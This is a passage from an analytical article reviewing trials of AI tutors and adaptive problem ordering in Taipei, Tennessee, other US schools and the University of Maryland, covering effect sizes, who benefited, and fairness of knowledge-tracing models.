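The estimate rises to 0.82 after a right answer and falls to 0.28 after a wrong one. The tutor moves the student on once the estimate passes a threshold, typically 0.95 (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019, *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*). In this example, a student who gets the first question right needs one more right answer to move on, while a student who gets it wrong needs three in a row. The same numbers also give the predicted probability that the next answer will be right. For a student at 0.82, it is 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2, or 0.69.

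### How the Taipei tutor chose problems

This method suits questions with one quick answer, but not programming homework. Students in Taipei could submit their code as often as they liked and had to solve each problem before going on, so everyone eventually got everything right. Most first submissions failed, often because of a typing error. Chung and colleagues therefore counted attempts instead, using a language model to read each student's series of submissions and count only those that changed the program's logic, not those that fixed typos or formatting. This count explained 14 percent of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8 percent for the raw number of submissions.

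Mastery in this system is a continuous quantity: the number of meaningful attempts a student would need on a standard problem. Lower is better. The system assumes that the number falls with practice towards a floor:

E′ = F + (E − F) × exp(−s(1.2 + d))

E is the number of attempts needed before the problem and E′ the number after it. F is the floor, s is the student's learning speed, and d is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). For a student who starts at 5 attempts and has a floor of 1, one easy problem lowers the number to 3.2 if the student learns fast (s = 0.5), but only to 4.5 if the student learns slowly (s = 0.1).

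The system has to infer which kind of student it is teaching as the student works. It keeps a list of possible learners, each with its own starting point, floor and speed, and gives each a weight. After every problem, it raises the weights of the learners that fit the observed number of attempts and lowers the rest, a technique called particle filtering. Suppose the list held only the fast and the slow learner above, with equal weights. The fast learner's weight would rise from 50 to about 63 percent if the student solved the easy problem in two attempts, and fall to about 22 percent if the student needed seven.

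To pick the next problem, the system simulates the next ten, starting with an easy, medium, hard or very hard one. It runs 50 simulations for each starting difficulty, scores them by how well the difficulty would suit the student, and chooses the start that scores best. It plans again from scratch after the student's next answer. The suitable difficulty depends on how much of the distance to the floor remains. An easy problem suits a student with more than 60 percent still to go, and a very hard one suits a student with 20 percent or less. The researchers set these cut-offs by hand. With these cut-offs, the fast learner is ready for a medium problem after one easy problem and the slow learner after five.

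Conversations with the chatbot matter mainly at the start of a module. Another program uses the student's earlier work to predict whether they will learn the new material quickly or slowly, and this prediction sets the initial weights. Its inputs include time per problem, meaningful attempts, and a score for the quality of the student's chats. The score gives more credit for asking for an explanation than for asking for the answer. Adding the measures that a language model extracted improved the prediction from 0.64 to 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

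### The trial and its main result

The course ran for about five months in the first half of 2025 in ten high schools. Students watched recorded lectures, then did about 15 practice problems per module with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which was instructed not to give away answers. Everyone had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. At the end, students sat a two-hour handwritten exam without devices, which external graders marked. The researchers also randomised the chatbot's teaching style, using three sets of instructions, but found no significant difference in exam scores.

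The researchers analysed 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Following their preregistered rules, they excluded 94 who did not take the exam and 29 from one classroom whom they flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students, whom those rules did not cover. These students had started early on an accelerated timetable, and because of technical delays the algorithm chose their problems for only about half the course. This last exclusion depends on school year and not on which problem order a student followed, so it should not make the two groups less alike, but it does affect the result.

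Excluding final-year students, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher than those with the fixed order. Including final-year students reduces the effect to about 0.11 SD, which is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The 0.15 SD figure is the better estimate of the system's effect when it works as intended, but a school system that expects similar delays might plan on 0.11 SD.

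The 0.15 SD gain was about 3.5 marks out of 100 on a difficult exam in which the fixed-order group averaged 32. Chung and colleagues equate this gain with six to nine months of schooling, because students in strong school systems improve by 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year on general tests. Those tests are a poor benchmark for an optional programming course, and Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

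The result is more impressive when compared with earlier attempts. In their review of adaptive ordering, Chung and colleagues list four trials that compared it with a steadily rising or spiralling order of difficulty, and none found a significant gain in test scores. All four were small, with at most 212 students. Many of the successes they list came from trials that compared adaptive ordering with a random order, which is easier to beat.

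### Beginners and experienced students

Beginners, who made up 53 percent of the sample, scored 0.215 SD higher with the adaptive order than with the fixed one (p = 0.012). Among students who already knew some Python, the difference was 0.008 SD. The effect was also larger in schools with lower entrance scores (0.173 SD, p = 0.045) than in more selective schools (0.039 SD, p = 0.752). Chung and colleagues conclude that adaptive ordering may help close the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students.

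These are separate tests for each group, but the paper's supplement tests the differences between groups directly, using the same model as in the first section, with adjustments for students' backgrounds. The estimates for Python experience below are relative to the score of beginners with the fixed order, which is set to zero.

| Group | Fixed order | Adaptive order | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
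| Some Python experience | 0.414 | 0.400 | −0.014 |
| Gap | 0.414 | 0.165 | −0.249 |

The point estimate suggests that the adaptive order removed more than half of the gap. But the interaction of −0.249 has a standard error of 0.135, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.51 to just above zero (p = 0.066). A trial this imprecise would reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 SD or more, so the advantage for beginners is likely but not established. One small earlier trial on the researchers' list, of a logic tutor for undergraduates, also found a significant benefit only for students with little prior knowledge.

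The evidence that the effect varied with school selectivity is much weaker. The interaction is −0.145 SD with a standard error of 0.148 (p = 0.328), so the gain could have been considerably larger in the less selective schools or somewhat larger in the more selective ones. Chung and colleagues also asked students about gender and parents' education but do not report whether the effect differed by either.

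The beginners in the trial were new to Python but not necessarily struggling at school. Everyone in the trial had volunteered for a course whose certificate could support a college application. About 40 percent had a parent with a master's degree or doctorate, and more than 90 percent of those who answered the survey had received private tutoring or attended a cram school at some point. The Hechinger Report questioned whether the system would work as well for less motivated students who are behind at school.

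The trial also does not show whether an AI tutor helps beginners at all, or whom it helps most. Both groups had the chatbot, so the 0.15 SD is the difference between two AI tutors rather than between an AI tutor and ordinary lessons. The chatbot could have helped experienced students more, for instance because they knew what to ask. In that case, the adaptive order would have offset part of a gap that the chatbot had widened. Testing this would require a third group without a chatbot.

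### Why a fixed order may fail beginners

Chung and colleagues argue that a fixed order suits the average student, and that beginners differ too much in how fast they learn for one order to suit them all. The fixed order they simulated had nine easy problems, then two medium, two hard and two very hard. A quick beginner may be bored well before the ninth problem, while a slow one may reach the last six too soon. Someone who already knows loops and lists can cope with either a fixed or an adaptive order, and has less to learn from both.

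The researchers attribute the gains to greater engagement. Students with the adaptive order completed about the same number of problems but spent three minutes longer on each. According to The Hechinger Report, this came to about an hour of practice per module, compared with half an hour or less in the other group. The adaptive order needed no more teaching, as Chung and colleagues point out, but over ten modules it would take roughly seven more hours of the students' own time.

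The researchers tested their explanation with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They estimated how much the adaptive order increased time on the platform and how much higher students scored when they spent more time, then multiplied the two. The result was 0.19 SD, slightly more than the whole effect, so by this estimate the extra time accounted for all of it. Using the number of attempts instead of time gave 0.15 SD.

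The trial randomised the order of problems but not the time students spent. Keen students probably work longer and also score higher for other reasons, which would make time look more valuable than it is. Chung and colleagues calculate that the indirect effect would vanish if the unmeasured influences on time and on scores had a correlation of 0.3. They regard the effect as fairly robust, but a correlation of 0.3 would not be surprising for something as pervasive as motivation.

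Working longer may not mean that students were more engaged, either. Students with the adaptive order received harder problems on average, and hard problems take longer. In the system's model, a very hard problem takes four times as many attempts as an easy one at the same level of mastery. The students' chats also scored higher for quality, but students have more to ask about when a problem is hard.

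Perhaps the fixed order was too easy, and one that became difficult sooner would have worked as well as adaptive choice for everyone. The researchers tried to rule this out with data from a pilot course that assigned difficulty at random. There, harder problems were associated with better exam results only among students who already knew Python, so difficulty alone should not have helped beginners. But that analysis includes only 28 students and adjusts for their school, subject and background, which leaves very little information for comparing beginners with the rest. A trial with a harder fixed order would directly test whether the original order was too easy. The mediation analysis also covers all students together, so it cannot show why beginners gained more.

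### When the model fits only the average learner

Adaptive ordering can help only if the software estimates students' knowledge accurately. Albert Corbett and John Anderson, who introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing, noticed that early versions overestimated weaker students and underestimated stronger ones, because the software used the same chance of learning for everyone. Weaker students got extra practice, but less than they needed. In the worked example above, the estimate after a wrong answer was 0.28, assuming a 0.1 chance of learning from each problem. For a slow learner whose real chance is 0.05, it should be 0.24. The excess is small, but the software adds a little at every problem, and a few lucky guesses can then raise the estimate past the threshold.

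Doroudi and Brunskill measured the error with simulated students, half of whom had a 0.05 chance of learning a skill from each problem and half a 0.3 chance. They fitted one model to both groups together, then used it to decide when each student had mastered the skill. The model moved 5.5 percent of the slow learners on before they had learned the skill, but only 0.3 percent of the fast ones. The average across both groups was 2.9 percent, within the 5 percent that a threshold of 0.95 allows, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem.

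Giving everyone the same amount of practice would have taken about 46 unnecessary problems per student to make the gap between the groups as small as it was under knowledge tracing, which took about five. Some learning platforms move students on after three right answers in a row. This rule failed 10.3 percent of slow learners and 0.9 percent of fast ones. Requiring five in a row almost eliminated the failures but doubled the unnecessary practice.

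Fitting a separate model to each group nearly closed the gap, to 3.0 percent against 2.0. This worked only because the simulated students acquired the skill suddenly, as the model assumed. When Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who improved gradually, slow learners had a 49 percent chance of getting the next question right at the point of supposed mastery, and fast learners had a 60 percent chance. Fitting separate models did not change that gap. A model of gradual learning that estimated each student's speed from their own answers raised both groups' chances above 95 percent.

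The Taipei system also models learning as gradual and estimates each student's speed, so it should be less prone to this error. In the researchers' simulations, however, it still gave slow learners problems almost as hard as those it gave fast learners, with an average difficulty of 2.68 compared with 2.76 on the scale from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). With each student's true speed as input, the slow learners' average would have been 2.27. The simulations drew on only ten students from the pilot and were run as if the system's model of learning were correct, so real students might fare better or worse.

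### Tests across demographic groups

Following simulations of slow learners, researchers have used records from real students to check whether knowledge tracing predicts the next answer equally well for different demographic groups. Zambrano and colleagues did this for 5,856 students in a small American city who used MATHia, a maths tutor for middle and high schools. The predictions were about equally accurate across race, gender, family income, special needs and English-learner status, and across combinations such as Black girls. MATHia may be an unusually favourable case, because its developers have spent over two decades revising problems that knowledge tracing predicted badly.

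Reading ability mattered more. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues studied 8,549 MATHia students and compared the quarter with the weakest predicted reading scores with the rest. Prediction errors were typically about the same size in both groups, but on average the model overestimated the weaker readers and underestimated the others. In 2021–22, weaker readers got 68.7 percent of answers right at the first attempt, against a prediction of 70.8 percent, while the others got 77.6 percent right, against a prediction of 75.2 percent. Corbett and Anderson had described this pattern, though the errors here were small and were smaller still the next year.

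Stinar and colleagues also report that the model was biased against weaker readers in 36 of the 50 skills they analysed, meaning that it predicted less mastery for them than for others. Weaker readers did get fewer answers right, so an accurate model would do the same, and the count is weak evidence of unfairness. The variation between skills is more informative. The predicted gap was about 1 percentage point for geometric transformations and 26 points for applying exponents. Some maths problems may partly test reading, in which case the software would treat a misread question as a gap in maths and assign more maths practice. Stinar and colleagues suggest tracking reading as a separate skill. Reweighting each group's answers when fitting the model, a standard correction, made almost no difference.

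Newer systems replace the four probabilities with neural networks. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested four such networks on 15.9 million maths answers from Eedi, a British learning platform. They measured how reliably each network gave a higher probability to right answers than to wrong ones, where 50 percent is chance. All four did worse for pupils from poorer families, identified by eligibility for free school meals or related funding. The shortfall was 1.8 percentage points in three networks and 2.3 in the fourth. The fourth was also the most accurate overall, at 80.7 percent against about 76 for the others. When the researchers removed its component for tracking the difficulty of individual questions, the extra accuracy and the extra bias both disappeared.

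Prediction accuracy rose by more than four points while the gap between poorer pupils and the rest grew by half a point, so predictions for poorer pupils almost certainly improved too, only by less. Dang and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy comes partly to the detriment of disadvantaged pupils, which seems too strong. Two standard methods of reducing bias failed to narrow the gap without badly reducing accuracy. The researchers do not claim that differences this small harm anyone's learning, and data on family income were missing for 71 percent of the pupils.

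They found hardly any gender difference on Eedi. In data from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, predictions were less accurate for women, but the difference was statistically significant only when the pass mark for a correct answer was set at 40 or 70, not at 60. This makes the finding a weak basis for calling a system either fair or unfair to women.

A tutor could predict equally well for all students and still not teach them equally well. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) defines an equitable tutor as one that brings each student to the greatest possible knowledge in the least time, and shows that a tutor that relies on standard knowledge tracing can fall short of this. To check a real tutor against this definition, researchers would have to test students on a skill soon after the software moves them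 on, and compare the results between groups. Chung and colleagues have the exam scores, practice records and background surveys needed for a rough version of this check in Taipei, but have not published one.

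## Tennessee: an AI tutor that struggling students seldom asked for help

Oreopoulos and Low tested an AI tutor in Hamilton County, Tennessee, a school district that includes Chattanooga. Unlike the students in Taipei, who had volunteered for an extra course, these students were in remedial maths because their schools had put them there for being behind. For two school years, from 2024 to 2026, they practised on Khan Academy with its chatbot, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. They did roughly as much practice as Khan Academy recommends, but most of them ignored the chatbot most of the time, even when they had just made a mistake.

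### The students and the lottery

The 18 middle schools in the trial already ran remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day, in groups of about four to eight. Oreopoulos and Low kept the sessions but replaced the work with Khan Academy exercises matched to each student's latest score on MAP, a standardised maths test. Students opened Khanmigo by clicking an icon beside the exercise or choosing a suggested request, such as one for help checking an answer.

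About two-thirds of the students qualified for free or reduced-price school meals. About 47 percent were Black, 30 percent white and 21 percent Hispanic. About a quarter had a disability that entitled them to special education, and one in ten had dyslexia. On average, they scored two-thirds of an SD below their grade as a whole in maths and 0.43 SD below it in reading. The reading gap matters because Khanmigo communicated only in writing.

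The researchers randomly assigned whole grades rather than individual students. In each school, one or two of the three grades used Khanmigo, and the rest continued their usual remedial work. Each remedial group belongs to one grade and usually has its own teacher, so assigning students individually would have left teachers running two programmes in one small group. Comparing grades within a school also means that both sides share the same leadership and surroundings. But this design gives less precise results. The researchers assigned only 53 grades, so the trial contains much less information than its 6,902 term-by-term results suggest.

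Students leave remedial maths when their scores improve, so comparing only the students still in the sessions would have left out those in the Khanmigo grades whom it had helped most. The researchers therefore included everyone who had ever joined, even the 40 percent who had left by the final term.

### A small gain that may owe little to the chatbot

Students in the Khanmigo grades gained 0.04 SD more per term than other students, and about 0.06 SD more over a school year. This yearly advantage was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised for nearly twice as many hours. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two years.

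These averages include students who had already left the sessions. In the second year, students in the Khanmigo grades spent about 61 percent of their terms in remedial maths. Scaling the effect up to a full year of participation gives 0.14 SD. This assumes that students stopped benefiting once they left. If they kept some of the benefit, the true figure is lower.

Only students who were behind received the programme, so even a small gain narrows the gap with their classmates, provided the classmates get nothing comparable. A gain of 0.06 SD a year would shrink the gap by about a tenth. The licence costs about $15 per student per year, so the programme may still be good value.

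It isn't possible to tell from the trial how much of the gain came from Khanmigo, because students got the chatbot and a new set of exercises at the same time. Many of the comparison grades also used maths software. In their remedial sessions, four of the schools used no software, four used only software and ten used a mixture, but none of the software included a chatbot. A third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo would have isolated the chatbot's effect.

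Without such a group, Oreopoulos and Low compare the Tennessee result with an earlier study of Khan Academy, from before it had a chatbot. In that study, an hour of practice produced an average gain of 0.0047 SD, and 0.0086 SD in the classes that converted practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The gain in Tennessee was 0.0072 SD per hour, so practice alone could account for all of it. But this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.015. The earlier study also found that weaker students learned less per hour, so one might have expected a Tennessee figure below 0.0047. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the higher figure to the close supervision in the sessions, but the chatbot could also have contributed.

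They also found that students who mastered more skills improved more on the test, while the number of chats made no difference among students who had mastered equally many. This is weak evidence against the chatbot, because if chatting helps students master skills, comparing students with equal mastery hides that benefit. Students may also chat more when they are stuck. Khanmigo's low use is a better reason to doubt that it contributed much.

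### What students typed

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched Khanmigo's message records to the exercises of 563 students. Counting clicks on suggested requests, 96 percent of the students wrote to it at least once, but the median student wrote on only a third of practice days. The records were also divided into sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. The median student wrote in 17 percent of the sessions that included a mistake. The least active tenth of students wrote in fewer than 4 percent of these sessions, and the most active tenth in at least half.

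Of the messages students sent, 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number with no explanation. Another 24 percent were clicks on suggested requests, and 13 percent were minimal replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer. A further 9 percent had nothing to do with maths, such as requests for essays, raps and jokes. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

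The bare answers are hard to interpret, as Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge. Khanmigo teaches by asking questions, so a student who types "48" may be making no effort or may be doing what it asked. Counting those answers, more than half the messages had some mathematical content, but students rarely started a mathematical exchange themselves.

Oreopoulos and Low had school records of students' race, income, disability and earlier scores, but they do not break down the messages by any of these. It is therefore unclear whether the heavy users were the stronger students in the remedial groups or the ones who most needed help. They also do not say whether dyslexic students avoided a tutor that required them to read and type.

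### Who gained in Tennessee

The researchers checked whether test gains differed between groups. They planned these comparisons in advance and described them as exploratory. The table shows how much more each group gained per term than other students did, with confidence intervals based on the published standard errors.

| Group | Extra gain per term (SD) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
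| Girls | 0.021 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Black students | −0.008 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Hispanic students | −0.004 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Students eligible for free or reduced-price meals | 0.005 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Students in special education | 0.002 | −0.05 to 0.06 |

All the estimates are close to zero, and Oreopoulos and Low conclude that they rule out only differences larger than about 0.05 SD. A difference of 0.05 SD, which would hardly matter in most trials, is larger than the average gain of 0.04 SD in this one. Students in special education may therefore have gained nothing, or more than twice as much as their classmates.

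The result for earlier maths scores is similarly inconclusive. Students who started one SD higher gained 0.013 SD more per term, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.09. In Sierra Leone, students with the same head start gained 0.195 SD more, but the average effect there was also about six times as large. If stronger students in Tennessee had pulled ahead in the same proportion, their advantage would have been about 0.03 SD, well within the interval. The Tennessee trial also included few high scorers, which made any advantage for them harder to detect.

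### The "5 percent problem" and the cost of asking

Laurence Holt described a "5 percent problem" in the magazine Education Next in 2024. According to Oreopoulos and Low, he meant that the most impressive results for learning software often come from the few students who choose to use it heavily. If 5 percent of a school's students use a program as recommended and gain 0.30 SD, while the rest barely open it and gain nothing, the school's average gain is 0.015 SD. The company can still truthfully report a gain of 0.30 SD among regular users. Some of that gain may also reflect those students' motivation. If they were already ahead, the program widens the gap.

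Scheduled sessions largely solved this problem for practice in Tennessee, as scheduled lessons had in Sierra Leone. Students in the Khanmigo grades averaged 30 minutes of practice a week, whereas the median American user of Khan Academy does a few hours a year. But writing to Khanmigo remained voluntary, and a few students did much of it.

Oreopoulos and Low draw on research in behavioural economics to argue that struggling students are the least likely to seek help unprompted. Asking takes immediate effort, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later. A single mistake matters so little that skipping the explanation seems harmless, but the skipped explanations add up. A lack of confidence or a belief that ability is fixed may also discourage students from asking.

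Khan Academy's leaders have conceded that most students made little use of Khanmigo, and they also noticed that students often struggled to formulate a question. A student who has no idea why an answer is wrong hardly knows what to ask. Typing a question is even harder for students who spell poorly or read slowly, a difficulty that voice tutors such as Goblins try to remove.

A tutor that withholds answers also offers less to a student who just wants to finish. Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase a message from one student who demanded the answer, saying the question already counted as wrong and there was no point in trying again. That is reasonable if a student can move on without understanding the mistake.

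The Tennessee trial did not test any of these explanations. It also cannot show that weaker students ask for less help than stronger ones, because almost all the students in it were behind.

### Opening the chat automatically

On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by itself shortly after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, overall or after mistakes, or in how much they wrote when they did. They could only compare students' use before and after the change, so something else that changed in the spring may have hidden an effect. Still, the result suggests that having to click to open the chat had not been the main obstacle. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to be active throughout practice, but that version reached schools after the trial had ended.

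### Help that starts after a mistake

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment in the same district, using NUMI, a maths platform the researchers built to step in as soon as students went wrong. In March 2026, nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8, most of them not in remedial maths, used it for one class period. About a week later they took a four-question test, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on another topic.

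NUMI randomly gave about half of the students an AI tutor. The others got the same videos, exercises and worked solutions without it. After a student's first mistake, the tutor automatically opened a guided walkthrough of the problem, with a question at each step, but students could skip it. Separately, the researchers randomly required about half of the students to get three questions in a row right before moving on. They hoped this rule would make students pay attention to the help, because anyone who didn't understand a mistake would probably stay stuck.

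Students did use this tutor. Those who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule received an average of 2.3 walkthroughs over about ten questions, and 42 percent typed at least one substantive message about the maths. Novelty may have increased use, since they had NUMI for only one lesson. The table compares students who had both the tutor and the rule with students who had only the rule. The first three rows cover mistakes on the first exercise, and the last two cover the matching test questions.

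| | Without AI tutor | With AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer right after a mistake | 31.7% | 40.2% |
| Further attempts needed for a right answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes until a right answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Question on practised topic right a week later | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| Question on other topic right a week later | 33.9% | 34.1% |

Students with the tutor needed fewer attempts but more time to recover from a mistake. The first three rows are less reliable than a simple comparison of randomised groups, because the tutor also changed who made mistakes. Students with the tutor could ask for a hint before answering, which prevented some errors and could also have helped with the next question. When Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to subtract the effect of those hints, the tutor's advantage almost disappeared for students who had made a mistake on the first question, but most of it remained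 for those who had made one on the second.

The evidence that students learned more is weak. The improvement of three percentage points a week later has a p-value of 0.065, and the improvement on the second practised question was only about one point. Among students who could move on freely, the tutor produced no clear gain. Without the tutor, the rule raised the share of students who got three in a row right on the first exercise from 30 to 58 percent, but did not improve test scores. In simulations by Doroudi and Brunskill, the same rule moved about a tenth of slow learners on too early.

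The rule may also have kept weaker students from reaching part of the lesson. Of those who had to follow it, 42 percent never got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise, and only 56 percent attempted the second, compared with 78 percent of students who could move on freely. Those who got stuck did much worse on the test a week later, so they were probably weaker to begin with. The tutor slowed students down further, which made it even harder to both understand one exercise and reach the next.

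This experiment cannot show whether the tutor helped some groups more than others, because the comparisons use a single test question per student and none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. Two measures of poverty gave opposite results. The tutor appeared to add 4.1 percentage points for students who got free school meals and 2.4 for the rest, but 0.8 points for students the district classified as economically disadvantaged and 4.4 for the rest. Students above the median in maths appeared to gain 3.0 points and those below it 0.5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

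### Human tutors beside a reading program

A person can notice when a child has stopped working and step in. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested this in two school districts where more than 80 percent of the children in the trials were economically disadvantaged. All of the children were supposed to use an AI literacy tutor for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. A lottery decided who would work alone and who in a small group with a human tutor.

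| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Setting | After-school programme | School day |
| Human tutors | Programme staff | Middle-school students |
| Children with a human tutor | 84 | 36 |
| Children working alone | 90 | 145 |

In each session, the human tutors talked with the children for about ten minutes, supervised them on the software for 15 minutes and ended with a short reflection. They did not teach reading. Children working alone were meant to use the software for the full 30 minutes, so they could easily have spent more time on it than the tutored children.

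Children working alone hardly used the program. Of these children, 39 percent in the first district and 47 percent in the second never opened it. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, far below the 30 minutes that the provider considers necessary for progress. In the weeks when children did log on, they averaged about 13 minutes in the first district and 26 in the second, but they logged on in only four or five weeks of programmes that lasted between 14 and 31 weeks.

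Human tutors added one minute a week in the first district and just over four in the second, or 22 and 98 minutes over the whole programme. Children with a tutor also read 71 to 80 percent more stories, but that was less than one extra story a week. Reading scores did not improve, which is hardly surprising given so little extra time, and the result is weak evidence about whether the software can teach reading.

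Among the children working alone, those who ever used the program tended to have higher earlier scores and were less likely to be in special education. This is the clearest sign in these studies that weaker students use an AI tutor less. Human tutors raised average use but did not clearly increase the share of children who ever logged on, so they may have done little for children who would not have used the program on their own.

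When a six-year-old never opens a program during the school day, an adult has usually chosen another activity, so reluctance to ask for help is probably not the main explanation. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, a news report on the trials, suggests that some children may have found the program dull, or that teachers may have directed them to other work. Robinson and colleagues add that staff may have made deliberate exceptions for children in special education. Some of these decisions may have been good, since the children could have been getting better teaching instead.

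### Tutors who approach low scorers first

If weaker students do not ask for help, a school can send help to them. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied such a policy in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, with 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one American middle school. The students practised maths on IXL, which chooses problems according to their answers. The researchers call it an AI tutor, but they do not describe it conversing with students. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that low performers used such software less than high performers, and that adding human tutors helped the low performers more.

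In the autumn of 2024, students used IXL without human tutors. In the spring, university students tutored them by video call twice a week. Students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test shared one tutor among about four, and the tutor checked on them without waiting for a question. Students at or above the median shared one tutor among about ten and had to ask for help in the chat or raise a virtual hand.

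Both groups increased their practice by similar amounts in the spring. Among the 287 students who had scored fairly close to the median, average time on IXL rose by 25 percent. The next table shows how fast those students improved on the MAP test, as a multiple of the national norm for growth in their grade.

| | Autumn, software only | Spring, with human tutors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median, tutor approaches the student | 1.19 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
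| At or above the median, student asks the tutor | 1.46 | 1.70 | 0.24 |

The group that tutors approached improved by an extra 0.75 of normal growth (p = 0.065). Gurung and colleagues conclude that the policy helped narrow achievement gaps. But no students continued without human tutors in the spring, so other changes at the school could have contributed. The winter MAP test was also used to measure both autumn and spring growth. If the lower group happened to do badly on it, their autumn growth would look too small and their spring growth too large.

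The most trustworthy comparison is between students just below and just above the median, who were almost alike but got different kinds of tutoring. In this comparison, students whom tutors approached did slightly worse, by 0.33 of normal growth, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Approaching students seemed to work better the further they were below the median, but that pattern was not statistically significant either (p = 0.25). On IXL itself the gap widened, because students at or above the median increased the number of skills they mastered by more than students below it did.

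If the policy does help weaker students, the reason may be the extra tutor time they get rather than tutors approaching them first. Tutors spent about seven and a half minutes per session with each student they approached, and between one and three minutes with each student who had to ask. A trial that gave both groups the same tutor time would show whether it matters who starts the conversation.

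## Maryland: a university AI assistant that lowered grades

Most students at the University of Maryland ignored their AI tutor, as students in Tennessee had, but the Maryland classes that had it finished the term with lower grades. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university built the tutor, called the Virtual Study Assistant, and wanted a trial before offering it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) compared classes with and without it in autumn 2025, covering 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course (classes that follow the same syllabus with different instructors), final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. But so few students used the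 assistant that it is hard to see how it could have lowered grades that much.

### An assistant that answered questions

The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and is now several generations old. When a student typed a question, the software searched the course's slides, readings and video transcripts and passed the relevant passages to the model along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, helps keep answers close to what the instructor teaches. Instructors chose which materials to include and whether the assistant answered directly or guided students towards an answer.

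The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guiding mode at the end of the term (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). The trial therefore tested something closer to a search engine for the course than to Khanmigo, which withholds answers. Students treated it like a search engine, asking for information, explanations or solutions in about 74 percent of their requests. Another 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7 percent were for feedback on their own work. The largest category includes both requests that replace thinking and requests that support it, so these figures do not show how many students were avoiding work.

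### Comparing instructors

Liu and colleagues grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which instructors in each group would add the assistant to their classes. Fifteen instructors added it and 15 did not. Students could choose whether to use it.

The same-course figure of 0.37 SD excludes groups that contained only similar courses. A newer draft of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also gives the estimate for all courses, a loss of 0.29 SD with a p-value below 0.10. If the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, as that notation usually means, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.6 SD to roughly zero. The same-course estimate compares more similar classes but relies on fewer instructors.

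The number of instructors matters more here than the number of students, because instructors differ in how hard their exams are and how generously they mark. If these differences typically made instructors' average grades vary by 0.4 SD, a comparison of 15 instructors with 15 others would have a standard error of about 0.15 SD from this source alone. Chance would then produce a gap of at least 0.29 SD, in either direction, about one time in 20. A common exam marked by outsiders, like the one in Taipei, would remove much of this noise.

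The number of instructors is slightly uncertain. A conference description of the trial, EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, mentions more than 40 instructors and 3,000 students. These larger numbers may only have been a plan, but if a quarter of the instructors left after the lottery, the two groups may no longer have been alike.

### A large effect from a tool that few used

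Only about 15 percent of students in the classes with the assistant ever used it, and about 40 percent of those used it for a single session. According to Bartanen, use was mostly in one or two science and technology courses, and most other courses had essentially none. Bartanen argues that an assistant used so little should have had almost no effect, and that readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason alone.

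The arithmetic supports this objection. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, their losses must account for the whole average drop. Dividing the 0.29 SD drop by the 15 percent of students who used the assistant gives a loss of 1.9 SD per user, enough to take a median student to about the third percentile. The same-course figure gives 2.5 SD, if uptake there was also 15 percent. One or two sessions with a chatbot could not plausibly lower grades that much. Either the assistant also lowered the grades of students who never opened it, or much of the difference came from something else, such as chance differences between instructors.

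The first possibility is conceivable. A blog post by L O L G O P (2026), *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, reports that grades were lower among non-users too, and suggests that an official assistant may have made AI seem more acceptable in those classes. Students might then have done more of their coursework with ChatGPT. To test this, researchers would need to know how much students in both groups used other AI tools, which the assistant's records cannot show.

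Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, commissioned the trial and co-wrote the paper. She told Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, that the trial had produced no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has not yet released the assistant more widely.

### Less activity on the course website

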